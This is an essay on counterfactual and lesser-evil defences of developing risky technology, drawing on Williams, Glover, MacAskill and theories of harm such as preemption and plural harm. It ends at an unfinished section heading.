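# "If we don't, someone else will": counterfactual and lesser-evil justifications for developing risky technology

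## What the defence claims and the terms needed to judge it

"If we don't, someone else will" is a common answer to the charge that a person, company or government should not make, sell or work on something dangerous. In a hypothetical case, a company is designing a cheap attack drone, and one of its engineers objects that buyers will use it carelessly and kill about 100 bystanders. The director accepts the estimate but replies that a rival firm has a similar design and will finish it if her company drops the project. Weapons scientists, owners of coal mines and AI companies have given much the same answer about their own work, and moral philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s over whether it justifies anything.

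The director may mean that the bystanders will die whichever firm builds the drone, so her company's part changes nothing. Or she may mean that the rival would build a worse drone, say one without the software that steers it away from crowds, so her own drone will save lives.

Both meanings occur in public arguments about selling arms. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, the political theorist James Christensen cites an allegation that Prince Charles once defended his appearance at a Dubai arms fair by saying that if Britain did not sell the weapons, someone else would. He also cites a similar argument from Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* calls this the inconsequence argument. It holds that the sale may be permissible because it leaves a regime's victims no worse off than they would have been without it. American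 officials use the same sentence to express a fear about who the other seller would be. Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth* (2023) recounts that the Trump administration gave this answer in 2019, after Congress voted to halt weapons deliveries to the Saudis and the Emiratis. The Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* traces the refrain to an assumption in American policy that customers whom Washington cuts off will turn to its competitors. That would be worse for American influence, but not necessarily for the people at whom the customers point the weapons.

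### The two arguments

The no-difference defence runs as follows.

1. If this agent refrains, someone else will do the same thing, with the same results.
2. A harm counts against an act only if the harm would not have happened without the act.
3. So the harm does not count against this act, and the act is not wrong, or is less wrong than it looks.

The first premise is a version of the replacement claim, the factual claim that if this agent refrains, someone else will do the same thing or something like it. Evidence can refute this claim, and there is some reason to ask for it because, as Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* points out, people mostly hear the argument from someone who stands to lose by refraining. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, also describes an "Iteration Effect", in which whoever takes the job that an engineer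 turns down leaves another job empty, somebody else fills that one, and so on. Comparing the engineer with a single replacement therefore leaves out most of what her refusal would change.

The second premise is a moral principle. Jonathan Glover (1975) thought that most people would not take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously once they considered particular cases, but that anyone who thinks moral decisions should depend mainly or wholly on differences in consequences would find it very hard to challenge. Consequentialists compare an act with its alternatives, so if the bystanders die under every alternative, their deaths give no reason to prefer one over another. The Butterflies and Wheels column overlooks this comparison when it disputes Glover's point by claiming that, on a consequentialist theory, an act with a bad consequence is wrong whoever else would have done it.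 A utilitarian can still care who does the deed because, as Charles Taliaferro (2017) notes, a person who inflicts an unfair injury may become more likely to commit further injustices than the replacement would have been. Kantians and virtue theorists, he adds, usually go further and hold that it matters a great deal in itself who does the harm, which means rejecting the second premise outright.

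The lesser-evil defence has different premises.

1. If this agent refrains, someone else will do something like it.
2. What the other would do is worse, and this agent's going ahead will prevent it.
3. An agent may do harm when doing so prevents a sufficiently greater harm.
4. So this agent may go ahead.

The second half of premise 2 is easy to overlook. If the rival will build its crowd-blind drone whatever the director does, her own drone prevents nothing and just joins it on the market. Most nonconsequentialists also accept some form of premise 3, according to Kerah Gordon-Solmon and Theron Pummer's *Lesser-Evil Justifications* (2022). In their formulation, the harm one can prevent must be great enough compared to the stringency of the rights that stand in the way.

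That condition makes the two defences differ. Suppose the company's drone would kill 100 people, and the rival would enter the market only if the company withdrew.

| Deaths from the rival's drone if the company withdraws | Effect of the company's going ahead | No-difference defence | Lesser-evil defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | Its factual premise holds | Fails, since the company prevents no greater harm |
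| 1,000 | 900 fewer deaths | Its factual premise is false, though the total is no worse | Possible, if the other conditions hold |
| 60 | 40 more deaths | Fails | Fails |

The no-difference defence is strongest when the substitute is perfect. The lesser-evil defence then fails, because the substitute would do no greater harm for the act to prevent. A director contradicts herself if she says that the rival's drone would be just as deadly and also that she is protecting the public from it. As the last row shows, a replacement may exist but be slower, smaller or less competent. The replacement claim is then true in its loose form but supports neither defence.

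### Harm and its baseline

To say that an act leaves someone worse off is to compare the result with a baseline, an alternative course of events. Daniel Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* gives a medical case against using the person's condition before the act as the baseline. A patient with a worsening disease receives a treatment and continues to decline, but more slowly than he would have without it. The treatment helped him, even though he is worse off than before he received it. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the disease's effects to the doctor. Medical researchers avoid this error by comparing treated patients with untreated ones.

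The counterfactual comparative account of harm adopts the same remedy. An act harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it:

harm to a person = their welfare without the act − their welfare with the act, when the result is positive.

In Immerman's example, you push a pedestrian out of the path of a car, and she skins her knee. For illustration, her welfare might be 9 with the skinned knee and 2 had the car hit her. Subtracting her welfare with the push from her welfare without it gives 2 − 9 = −7, so the push benefited her by 7. Had there been no car, and had she walked on with a welfare of 10, the same push would have harmed her by 1. The same subtraction applies to dangers that may never materialise. AI companies use the term marginal risk for the danger a system adds to what others would create anyway.

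Philosophers have found the account attractive partly because it fits cases like these, and Immerman, who defends a competing account, calls it the most popular account of harm. But it has a startling implication in the drone case. If the rival's drone would have killed the same bystander at the same moment, the company has not harmed her, because her welfare is the same with and without the company's act. The standard objection is based on preemption, in which one cause produces a harm before a second, waiting cause can produce the same harm.

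*What it means for an event to harm* (Yan Kai Zhou, 2024) states an alternative, causal account, on which an event harms a person if and only if it causes that person to be worse off. Zhou's preferred version compares the person's condition with how she was before and requires that the event caused the decline, so the doctor does not count as causing the harm done by the disease. The skinned knee still counts as a harm in one respect, even though the push saved the pedestrian from something far worse. The company's drone also harmed the bystander, on this version, because it caused her death, whatever a rival was about to do. Until someone defends a choice between these accounts, a developer cannot show that it did not harm people just by showing that they are no worse off than they would otherwise have been.

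Even the counterfactual account compares outcomes separately for each person. Suppose the rival would have sold its drone to a different army in a different war. The toll is 100 either way, but the 100 people whom the company's drone kills would otherwise have lived, and each of them loses their life. Equal totals are therefore enough for the no-difference defence only if totals are all that matters. The director also can't use the lesser-evil defence by counting the other 100 lives as the good she achieves. In the simplest exchange of this kind, one innocent bystander is killed as a side effect of saving one victim. *The Limits of Self-Defense* treats this as disproportionate because the bystander's death is not substantially less bad than the death it prevents.

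### Proportionality and necessity

Defensive harm is proportionate if the harm it prevents is great enough relative to the harm it does and the rights it infringes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of Angela, who is about to slap Victoria. Victoria can stop her only by killing her with a flamethrower, which would be disproportionate, so she must put up with the slap.

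Unlike Angela, who is an aggressor, bystanders have done nothing to weaken their rights, so the standard for harming them is much stricter. In the usual example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Most people think diverting it is permissible, though the workman keeps his right not to be killed. According to the encyclopedia, that right is why the good achieved must substantially exceed the harm caused, rather than save only slightly more lives, and why many people think the victims of a lesser evil are owed compensation.

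Gordon-Solmon and Pummer offer a simple model of how large the disparity must be. If saving N lives makes it permissible to contravene a right, then saving more than M × N lives makes it obligatory, where M is greater than 1. With N = 3 and M = 5, a passer-by may, but need not, divert the trolley to save between 3 and 15 people. Pushing the workman in front of the trolley uses him as a means, which contravenes a more stringent right, so N might be 100 and the optional range would run from 100 to 500. They argue that the range exists because the reasons on each side only roughly balance. The same may be true for someone torn between careers in law and philosophy, for whom a slightly higher legal salary would not settle the choice. They are replying to Helen Frowe, who holds that an agent with a lesser-evil justification must almost always act on it.

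If these illustrative ratios carry over to larger numbers, a drone that kills 100 people as a side effect and prevents 1,000 other deaths falls inside the optional range. The director could then say "we may build it". She would need either more lives saved or Frowe's view to support the stronger claim that "we must build it".

Necessity requires that no less harmful way of preventing the greater harm be available. Someone who can stop a murderous attacker by breaking his arm may not kill him, even though killing him would be proportionate. The alternatives must be real, and their chances of success matter. In the encyclopedia's example, killing the attacker gives the victim a 0.9 chance of survival. Killing him still seems necessary if breaking his arm gives only a 0.1 chance, but perhaps not if it gives a 0.7 chance.

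This condition is especially demanding for developers because a rival, unlike a trolley, can change its mind. *Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil* concerns choices of this kind, in which a person does a lesser evil to prevent someone else from doing a greater one, and which would never arise if everyone were conscientious. The director therefore has to consider whether she could stop the rival by other means, such as an agreement or an appeal to a regulator, and how likely each is to work. A good prospect of a treaty might defeat her case, though a remote hope of one would not.

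### Judging the act and judging the agent

A justification is different from an excuse. A man who breaks a neighbour's window to rescue a child from a fire has a justification. If the smoke came from a smoke machine at a party, but he had good reason to think there was a fire, he has an excuse. In *Justifications and Reasons*, the legal philosopher John Gardner describes most excused acts as unjustified acts done out of a justified belief, emotion or decision. On this view, a director who believes on good evidence that a rival is close behind, when no rival exists, has an excuse for building the drone but no justification.

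An act is permissible if the agent may do it, and the agent is blameworthy if they deserve criticism for doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) borrows an example from Judith Thomson in which you come home and flip the light switch, and through a freak coincidence this badly burns your neighbour. Given all the facts, you ought not to have flipped the switch, but nobody would blame you. Some philosophers hold that facts you don't know have no bearing even on what you ought to do. On their view, a well-supported but false replacement claim could make an act permissible, whereas on the view that all the facts matter, it could only protect the agent from blame.

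The remaining distinction is between normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, whether or not the agent responds to it, and a motivating reason is the consideration for which the agent acts. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. One normative reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity, but the minister's motivating reason may be that her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks.

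Gardner holds that an act is justified only if there is a good enough reason for it and the agent acts for that reason. Someone who mows the lawn at daybreak to annoy the neighbours is not justified, even if the grass needed cutting and the weather was fine. His opponents, who treat justification as objective, require only that the good reason exist. In everyday decisions, Gardner requires the agent to act on only one of the reasons that together outweigh those against the act. A director who wants both the profit and the lives saved could therefore meet his condition, but one who wants only the profit could not. A harder case lies between them, in which the danger from the rival is what Frances Kamm calls a condition of action, a fact the agent does not aim at but without which she would not have acted.

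### Four questions for every case

Anyone who gives the defence faces four questions. If the answer to the first is no, both defences fail and the agent's mistake can at most excuse her, unless what she ought to do depends only on her evidence.

1. Is the replacement claim true? Who would step in, how soon, and with what results?
2. Does the baseline settle who is harmed, or do the counterfactual and causal accounts give different answers?
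3. Is the act the lesser evil, by a wide enough margin and with no less harmful way to prevent the greater one?
4. Does it matter why the agent acted, and if so, does it bear on whether the act was permissible or only on whether the agent deserves blame?

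## The chemist offered a job in weapons research

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. Poor health rules out many jobs, so his wife supports the family. They struggle to look after their small children, and the strain is harming the children. An older chemist who knows all this offers to get George a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he replies that George's refusal won't make the job or the laboratory go away. If George declines, the post will certainly go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously than George would. The older chemist is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife, whom he loves deeply, sees nothing particularly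 wrong with the research.

Bernard Williams (1973) invented George in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* as part of an attack on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. The older chemist's first point, that the job won't go away, sounds like the no-difference defence. His second point, that the rival is keener, undermines that defence because it means George's choice does make a difference. This leaves a lesser-evil defence, which is in one way better than the drone company's because the laboratory has only one post, and George keeps the rival out by taking it.

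### Why a utilitarian would take the job

If George accepts, his family will have money and the research will go more slowly. Williams thinks utilitarians must find it obvious, as well as correct, that George should accept, because they are committed to what he calls negative responsibility. They attach value to states of affairs, so they judge George's choice only by what the world will contain if he accepts or declines. If he knows that declining will lead to the worse outcome, they hold him as responsible for it as for something he did himself, even if another person's decision comes between his choice and the result. Williams regards this as an extreme form of impartiality. In many moralities, "it's me" is no reason why a benefit should go to me rather than to you, and consequentialists say the same about which of us produces a harm.

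A utilitarian who disliked this conclusion might look for further effects that reverse it, such as George being so wretched with guilt in the job that the gains disappear. Williams replies that if accepting is otherwise for the best, George's guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards, and a utilitarian can't consistently give it much weight. He gives the example of a society in which most people are so prejudiced against a small, harmless minority that the sight of its members distresses them. If that distress counts, removing the minority could be the best option by utilitarian standards. A utilitarian can avoid this result by ignoring distress that depends on irrational views, but then he has to ignore George's guilt as well.

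Other people might also follow George's example. Williams dismisses this possibility, saying that George isn't in a public enough position and that other people's motives on such an issue are probably already fixed. That seems too quick, since young chemists presumably notice which jobs their friends take. Jonathan Glover later gave considerable weight to effects of this kind.

### The objection from integrity

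Williams bases his own objection on what he calls commitments, which people have in addition to wants such as food and comfort. They may be committed to a person, a career or a cause, and one cause he mentions is the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. Utilitarians should welcome commitments, because people who pursued only happiness would have little to be happy about. But when the utilitarian calculation goes against George's commitment, he must regard it "as one satisfaction among others, and a dispensable one". He must also do so because of what somebody else wants, since the calculation might favour refusing the job if the rival were lazier.

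Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense, because it cuts him off from the convictions that his actions come from. He doesn't mean that George would be unhappy if he gave up his cause, since a utilitarian can count unhappiness. Williams thinks the argument is already over once George is willing to look at his commitment in that way. His objection relies on the distinction between George's projects and other people's, rather than the one between doing harm and allowing it, which he considers too unclear to settle hard cases.

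Williams concludes that the utilitarian solution is wrong for George, though probably right in his companion case, where a traveller called Jim can save nineteen people by killing one. He gives his verdict on George in a single sentence, and admits that his considerations don't in themselves solve practical dilemmas. He doesn't say how dangerous the rival would have to be before George should take the job. When he discusses Jim, he asks how much it matters that the people at risk are actual and present, rather than hypothetical, future or elsewhere. In George's case, nobody at risk is there to beg him to take the job. If the rival were about to perfect a weapon for use against a particular town, George's position would be much more like Jim's, and it would be harder for him to refuse on grounds of integrity.

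### Glover on small differences and no difference

Glover's paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) opens with a scientist in much the same position. He admits that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical and biological weapons, but says that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover observes that this excuse, if good, would also cover a hired killer or a police torturer, since there is always someone else to do those jobs too. Glover nevertheless sides with the consequentialists and looks for mistakes in how people apply the argument.

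Glover first separates the claim that an act makes little difference from the claim that it makes none. People make the first claim about famine, where a donation seems tiny compared with the need. Glover thinks this is often an illusion of scale, because saving one life matters just as much when millions of other people are hungry. But some effects really are tiny. A person who runs a heater during a power shortage might lengthen everyone's power cut by a hundredth of a second. For such cases Glover proposes a principle of divisibility, which counts each act as a fraction of the noticeable harm the acts cause together.

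His example is a village where 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, and the bandits go home believing that none of them has harmed anyone, though the villagers have again lost their lunch. Under the same principle, a chemist in a laboratory of 100 could not treat his own contribution as nothing. But the principle doesn't rebut the claim that somebody else would have made the same contribution.

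That chemist is making the second claim, that his act makes no difference. Glover rejects the familiar retort "What if everyone did that?" He draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to include every circumstance that affects the outcome. The question then becomes what would happen if every qualified biologist accepted such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. The answer, as for one biologist, is that it would make no difference. Leaving out the circumstances changes the answer but can lead to disaster, as when a state disarms because it would be good if all states did, and its armed neighbours destroy it.

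Glover also considers fairness. Someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, which is unfair to them, but a voter who stays at home when his party is sure to win doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, points out that people who care about fairness think it wrong to leave the work to others even when this doesn't burden them. The disagreement would matter to George if other chemists had already made sacrifices by turning down the post.

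### Side effects and spirals

Glover has more confidence in the argument from side effects. Even if someone else will do the job, accepting it may have worse total consequences than declining. A chemist who declines can look for more useful research, which the other applicants may not want to do. If he accepts, he lends the field some standing among colleagues who respect his views. Refusing on principle may also do a little to improve the moral climate of science, whereas applicants who fail to get the post will probably just complain about the shortage of scientific jobs. And if he declines, he can campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite.

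The job may change the chemist too. Glover imagines him taking it intending to work as slowly as he can without being sacked. He may get used to deceit at work and find it hard to keep out of the rest of his life. He may also feel disgusted with himself, even if he still thinks his reasons were good, and Glover believes people need some self-respect to behave morally at all. These dangers matter in George's case because the argument for hiring him depends on his being the less productive of the two candidates. If he comes to enjoy the work or wants a promotion, that argument fails.

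Side effects can also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. A small party that gains votes looks more likely to win, which brings it more votes. It is hard to say where a spiral begins or how quickly it will grow, but Glover thinks a rational consequentialist will take any possible spiral into account. Refusals by chemists might form a spiral if each made the next easier, until the laboratory had trouble recruiting.

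Glover accepts that side effects may not always defeat the argument. If the scientist has little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of finding other work, he says, the balance may favour taking the job. Where it does, he thinks people should accept the no-difference argument rather than look for an absolute prohibition to block it. He adds that it may sometimes be better not to publicise this, and jokes that he has hidden the remark at the end of his paper.

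### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose George would do 60 units of weapons work a year and his rival 100. If only those two numbers matter, George reduces the total by 40 units a year when he accepts the job.

But the rival still needs a job. Suppose he takes a post at a second weapons laboratory that would otherwise have gone to a chemist who would have done 70 units, and that this chemist leaves weapons research. The second laboratory now produces 30 units more than it would have, so the overall reduction is only 10. This is the start of the chain of replacements that Todd calls the Iteration Effect.

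Finally, suppose George's refusal would persuade a colleague to give up some consulting for the weapons laboratories, and that nobody would replace the 15 units the colleague was contributing. If George accepts, the colleague continues consulting as before.

| What the calculation includes | Total if George accepts | Total if George declines | Effect of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| George and his rival in the first post | 60 | 100 | 40 fewer |
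| The second laboratory as well | 60 + 100 = 160 | 100 + 70 = 170 | 10 fewer |
| The colleague as well | 160 + 15 = 175 | 170 + 0 = 170 | 5 more |

Other assumptions change the result more. If the second laboratory would otherwise have left its post empty, George's acceptance adds 60 units a year even before counting the colleague, because George and the rival would both be doing weapons work. If the rival would otherwise have gone to a drug company, the original reduction of 40 still holds, and the rival's work on medicines might also count in favour of accepting. The older chemist claims to know who will take the post if George declines, but he doesn't say where that man will go if George accepts. Without knowing that, George can't tell whether accepting would slow the research.

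### Clean hands

George might answer that he refuses to make these weapons, whatever the overall consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Nobel lecture in which the novelist said that a brave person can let the lie come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover objects that other people are likely to suffer when someone puts his own innocence first. He recalls a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked woman in a lake of fire whose one good deed was to give an onion to a beggar. Her guardian angel holds out the onion and begins to pull her to safety, but other sinners catch hold of her. She kicks them away, saying that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

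Glover also replies directly to Williams that a person can overrule a moral feeling without losing his integrity. Someone who is revolted by experiments on animals, for example, may think about the experiments' medical value and decide that his first reaction was excessive. Moral feelings are also hard to tell apart from other feelings. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday, and his guilt may feel just like a believer's. These replies work well against someone who relies on a feeling, but less well against George if he has thought carefully about chemical weapons and still opposes them.

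Glover also objects that the Solzhenitsyn principle assumes that harmful acts are worse than equally harmful omissions, which he doubts. Williams could answer that he had relied instead on the distinction between one person's projects and another's. He would then have to explain why that distinction should matter to the people the rival's weapons might kill.

Glover thinks the principle appeals to us partly because we confuse judging acts with judging people. If Jim said that he couldn't bring himself to shoot anyone, we might admire his character and still think he had made the wrong decision. We would admire him less if he said that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and wanted to preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives. Glover also thinks that Solzhenitsyn's defiance did incalculable good in Russia and was worth the risk on consequentialist grounds. Where the penalties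 are milder, acts of moral independence still weaken social pressure and reverence for those in power. Glover could therefore also see some value in George's refusing the job, but that value would depend on other people hearing about it.

### Replaceability as career advice

William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, turned this reasoning into advice for graduates. His example is Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who might save nine, so by taking it she saves only one extra life a week. If she instead took a job paying $150,000 and gave away two-thirds of her salary, nearly all of that money would be extra income for charity, because the person who would otherwise have had the job would have donated very little.

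MacAskill argues that this often makes it better to earn and donate even in careers he calls morally controversial, including those in petrochemicals, some kinds of finance and the arms industry. Suppose Sophie becomes a petrochemical engineer. Someone else would have done the job, so she probably adds no carbon emissions, and might reduce them if she is careful. Nobody is worse off for her decision, and her donations help people. He doesn't extend the argument to hit men or concentration camp guards, because he says the moral reasons against those jobs are much stronger and a morally sensitive person would be very unlikely to manage the work.

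The petrochemical case depends on an assumption that fits badly with the charity case. Sophie's replacement at the charity is less efficient because a good selection process picks the best candidate. An oil company presumably tries to pick the best candidate too, so Sophie will be better at producing oil than the person she displaces. She can avoid this only by doing the job less well than she could. MacAskill gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. But Schindler did more good than a replacement would have because he sabotaged production, which few employees could keep up for a whole career.

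MacAskill concedes that a financial trader, such as one who speculates on wheat, makes different trades than her replacement would and so harms different people. If she does less harm in total, he compares her to someone who diverts a runaway trolley towards fewer people. If she does as much harm or more, her donations have to do far more good than the harm she causes. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre cites a Wall Street veteran, Allen, who says that everyone in mortgage securitisation would have to give away more than they had ever made to undo the damage. If he is right, a donor in that industry would have to show that most of her share of the damage would have happened without her, or that her donations did much more good per dollar than repairing the damage would.

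MacAskill grants, for the sake of argument, that Williams is right about George, but he thinks few graduates are in George's position. Many have no deep commitment that rules out the careers open to them, and others have misunderstood their own commitments. A climate campaigner may recoil from oil companies because people who work for them usually damage the climate. If she cares most about the climate, and could protect it better by taking an oil company's salary and giving it away, integrity requires her to revise her attitude. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing the job would have.

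The same reasoning is awkward for Williams, who gave the *abolition* of chemical and biological warfare as an example of a commitment. If George is committed to abolition, he might serve his cause by taking the job and keeping a zealot out of the laboratory. His integrity gives him a reason to refuse only if he is also committed to taking no part in such work.

### Why replacement is often incomplete

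80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill and Todd founded, later warned its readers against relying on this argument. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd writes that people were using it to ignore both the harm they would do in a bad job and the good they would do in a good one. The argument shows only that a person's real effect is smaller than it looks. If half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a lot of harm.

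An employer may find nobody else at the same salary and leave the post empty. In the simplest version of George's calculation, this can be included by making *p* the chance that the rival takes the post if George declines. The expected amount of weapons work if he declines is then 100 × *p*. Accepting reduces the total only if this is more than 60, so *p* must be above 0.6. Williams stipulated that the rival would certainly take the post, but a real applicant rarely knows this. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. Even if there is a replacement, the first choice is often much better than the second, because organisations find it hard to hire. Displaced candidates also go to work elsewhere, and the effects are hard to trace.

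Todd once commented under Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that people often misuse the replaceability argument to claim that a harmful job does no net harm. He added that 80,000 Hours had never said this. The 2015 article, however, admits that 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested in its early days that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. The article apologises, mainly because the idea may have discouraged people from joining organisations that do a lot of good.

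The article also gives reasons against harmful work that don't depend on how replaceable the worker is. Such work could damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do it. And on most non-consequentialist theories, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway.

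## The victim who would have died anyway

Two assassins, Adler and Baker, have each taken a contract to kill Vera, a healthy woman who would otherwise have another forty good years. Adler shoots her at noon, and she dies at once. Baker was also aiming at her and would have shot her at 12:01, but he sees her fall and leaves without firing.

This is a case of preemption, and it is the most favourable kind for the no-difference defence, because Baker was certain to act, would have acted almost immediately, and would have done the same thing to the same person. A developer who cites a rival can rarely claim all three. George couldn't either, since his rival would have been keener on the research than he was.

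### How most of the harm disappears

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the counterfactual comparative account in terms of possible worlds. An event is harmful overall for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen. To apply this to Adler, remove his shot and change as little else as possible. Baker is still on his roof with a loaded rifle, so he shoots Vera at 12:01, and she has gained one minute. If her welfare is simply the number of good minutes she has after noon, then

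harm of Adler's shot = 1 minute without the shot − 0 minutes with it = 1 minute.

Forty years contain about 21 million minutes, so Baker's presence has reduced the harm Adler does to about one 21-millionth of what it would otherwise have been. If Baker had been planning to use a slow, painful poison, the harm might even be negative, meaning that Adler would have benefited Vera by shooting her.

Baker hasn't harmed her either, because he never fired. So Vera has lost forty years of life, but neither of the men who set out to kill her has done her more than a minute's worth of harm. Most people find this very hard to believe. They think Adler did Vera about as much harm as one person can do to another, whether or not Baker was on the other roof.

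The difficulty also arises when no one is to blame. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The heart attack seems terrible for him, even though he was about to die anyway.

### Accepting that Adler did little harm

Some defenders of the account think its verdict is less strange than it looks. David Boonin imagines a police officer who is about to write you a $25 parking ticket, but instead takes four quarters from your unlocked car and feeds the meter. Since you would otherwise have gotten the ticket, it seems right that taking the dollar didn't harm you. Boonin says the same about a case by Alastair Norcross in which an enraged man chokes a philosopher, whom he would have dismembered if he hadn't been learning to manage his anger.

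Boonin's comparison is convincing if the officer had only two options. But suppose he could also have walked away, though he wouldn't have. Then he took a dollar from you that he could have left alone, and it is much more natural to say that he harmed you. The enraged man could perhaps have left the philosopher alone too. The counterfactual account compares an act with what the agent *would* otherwise have done, even if he *could* have done something much better. Adler could have shouted a warning to Vera or told the police about Baker, and it hardly counts in his favour that he would never have done so.

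A defender of the account can condemn Adler without saying he did much harm. If a stranger lets himself into your flat while you are away, sleeps in your bed and leaves everything as he found it, he has wronged you without making you worse off. Adler likewise wronged Vera by violating her right not to be killed, and he did it deliberately and for money.

This leaves the defender to explain why killing Vera was so much worse than sleeping in her bed. Harm doesn't easily explain the difference, because the killing shortened her life by only a minute. Perhaps the right not to be killed is so strong because killing usually does people much more harm, but then it is puzzling that the right keeps its full strength when the harm is so small. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) calls Neil Feit's defence of giving harm a smaller part in moral theory the most elaborate one, but argues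 that it fails.

Anyone who wants to use the lesser-evil defence also faces a problem. If Adler's shot does a minute's worth of harm, then saving a stranger from a mild headache might outweigh that harm, and Vera's right would be the only objection to shooting. Anyone who accepts this result needs a separate account of how strong that right is.

LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) describes the work of Adam Wingårdh, who thinks that objections from special cases have limited force against counterfactual accounts. He may be right about a general theory of harm. But a developer who says that a rival would have done the same thing is claiming to be in the special case where the harm would have happened anyway.

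### Counting what the assassins do together

Derek Parfit instead proposed, in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that an act which harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Feit later developed this into a theory of plural harm, in which several events can harm someone together even if none does so alone. In *Plural harm* (2023), Carlson, Johansson and Risberg compare this to pearls that form a circle together, though no single pearl forms one.

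They illustrate the idea with two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot harms him on the counterfactual account, since he would have died at that moment without it. In the simplest version of the theory, a group of events harms a person if it meets two conditions:

1. The person would have been better off if none of the events had happened.
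2. No smaller group taken from those events meets condition 1.

The two shots pass this test. If we add the song of a nearby blackbird, the group of three fails, because the two shots are enough without the song.

Vera's case is harder because Baker never fires, so there is no second shot to add to Adler's. For cases like this, Feit looks for something that did happen and that explains what would have happened next. He points to the attacker's rage in the choking case, and the obvious candidate in Vera's is Baker's decision to take the contract. Adler's shot meets condition 1 on its own, because it shortened her life by a minute, so the theory also has to measure degrees of harm, which Feit's fuller version does. If neither the shot nor Baker's decision had happened, Vera would have lived forty more years. Removing only one of them would have given her at most a minute, so together they do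 forty years' worth of harm.

This account treats Adler and Baker too much alike. Both contribute an event to the harmful pair, though one of them killed Vera and the other went home. The account also works only if the replacement has already done something. If no rival would start work until a company withdrew, it is unclear what the company's act could combine with to form such a pair.

Carlson and colleagues find a contradiction in how Feit extends the simple test. Suppose three people shoot a man, and any two of the bullets would have killed him but one would not have injured him. The simple test implies that each pair of shots harms him but all three together do not. To avoid this, Feit also counts a collection of harmful groups as harmful. Now suppose a man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers, which cure the headache but give him heartburn. One pill would have cured it without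 the heartburn, and he would have taken either pill without the other. Each pill was harmful, because without it he would have had no heartburn, so on Feit's view the two together harmed him. Yet without both he would still have the headache, so the two together also benefited him. This is a contradiction because the theory is about overall harm and benefit, and nothing can be both harmful and beneficial overall for the same person.

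Petersson (2018), in *Over-determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, objects to the comparison used to establish plural harm. When two people shoot at once, on that theory we compare the outcome with what would have happened if neither had fired. But the pair of shots would also not have occurred if only one of them had fired, and the victim would still be dead. Petersson concludes that the pair makes no difference for the worse. He would give up plural harm and keep the idea that harming someone means making a difference for the worse. He thinks giving up plural harm affects judgements of wrongness and responsibility less than one might expect.

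### Defining harm without a comparison

On Elizabeth Harman's account, you harm someone if you cause them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. Adler caused Vera's death, so he harmed her, whatever Baker would have done. Seana Shiffrin also denies that harm depends on how the victim would otherwise have fared. She imagines a rich man who drops cubes of gold from a plane as gifts. One of them breaks a man's arm. The gold makes the injured man far better off overall, but Shiffrin still counts the broken arm as a harm.

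Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) object in *Counterfactual harm* that some harms don't put anyone in a bad condition. A thief who steals half of your lottery jackpot has surely harmed you, though having half a jackpot is not a bad state. Death raises a different difficulty. Vera isn't in pain after noon, so the natural explanation of why her death is bad is that she lost forty good years. That is a comparison with a longer life, which Harman's account was supposed to do without. The counterfactual account can easily make this comparison when there is no Baker. It can also explain why death might not harm someone whose remaining life would have been only misery.

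Harman's account also needs a theory of causation. On the simplest theory, Adler caused Vera to be dead at 12:02 only if she would have been alive then without his shot, and she wouldn't have been. A causal definition of harm would then imply that Adler didn't harm Vera, just as the counterfactual account does. Zhou, who defends a causal account of harm that compares people with how they were before, assumes that simple theories of this kind are false and that philosophers have developed better ones. The assumption seems reasonable, since Adler's bullet killed her and Baker never fired.

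### Responsibility for what one causes

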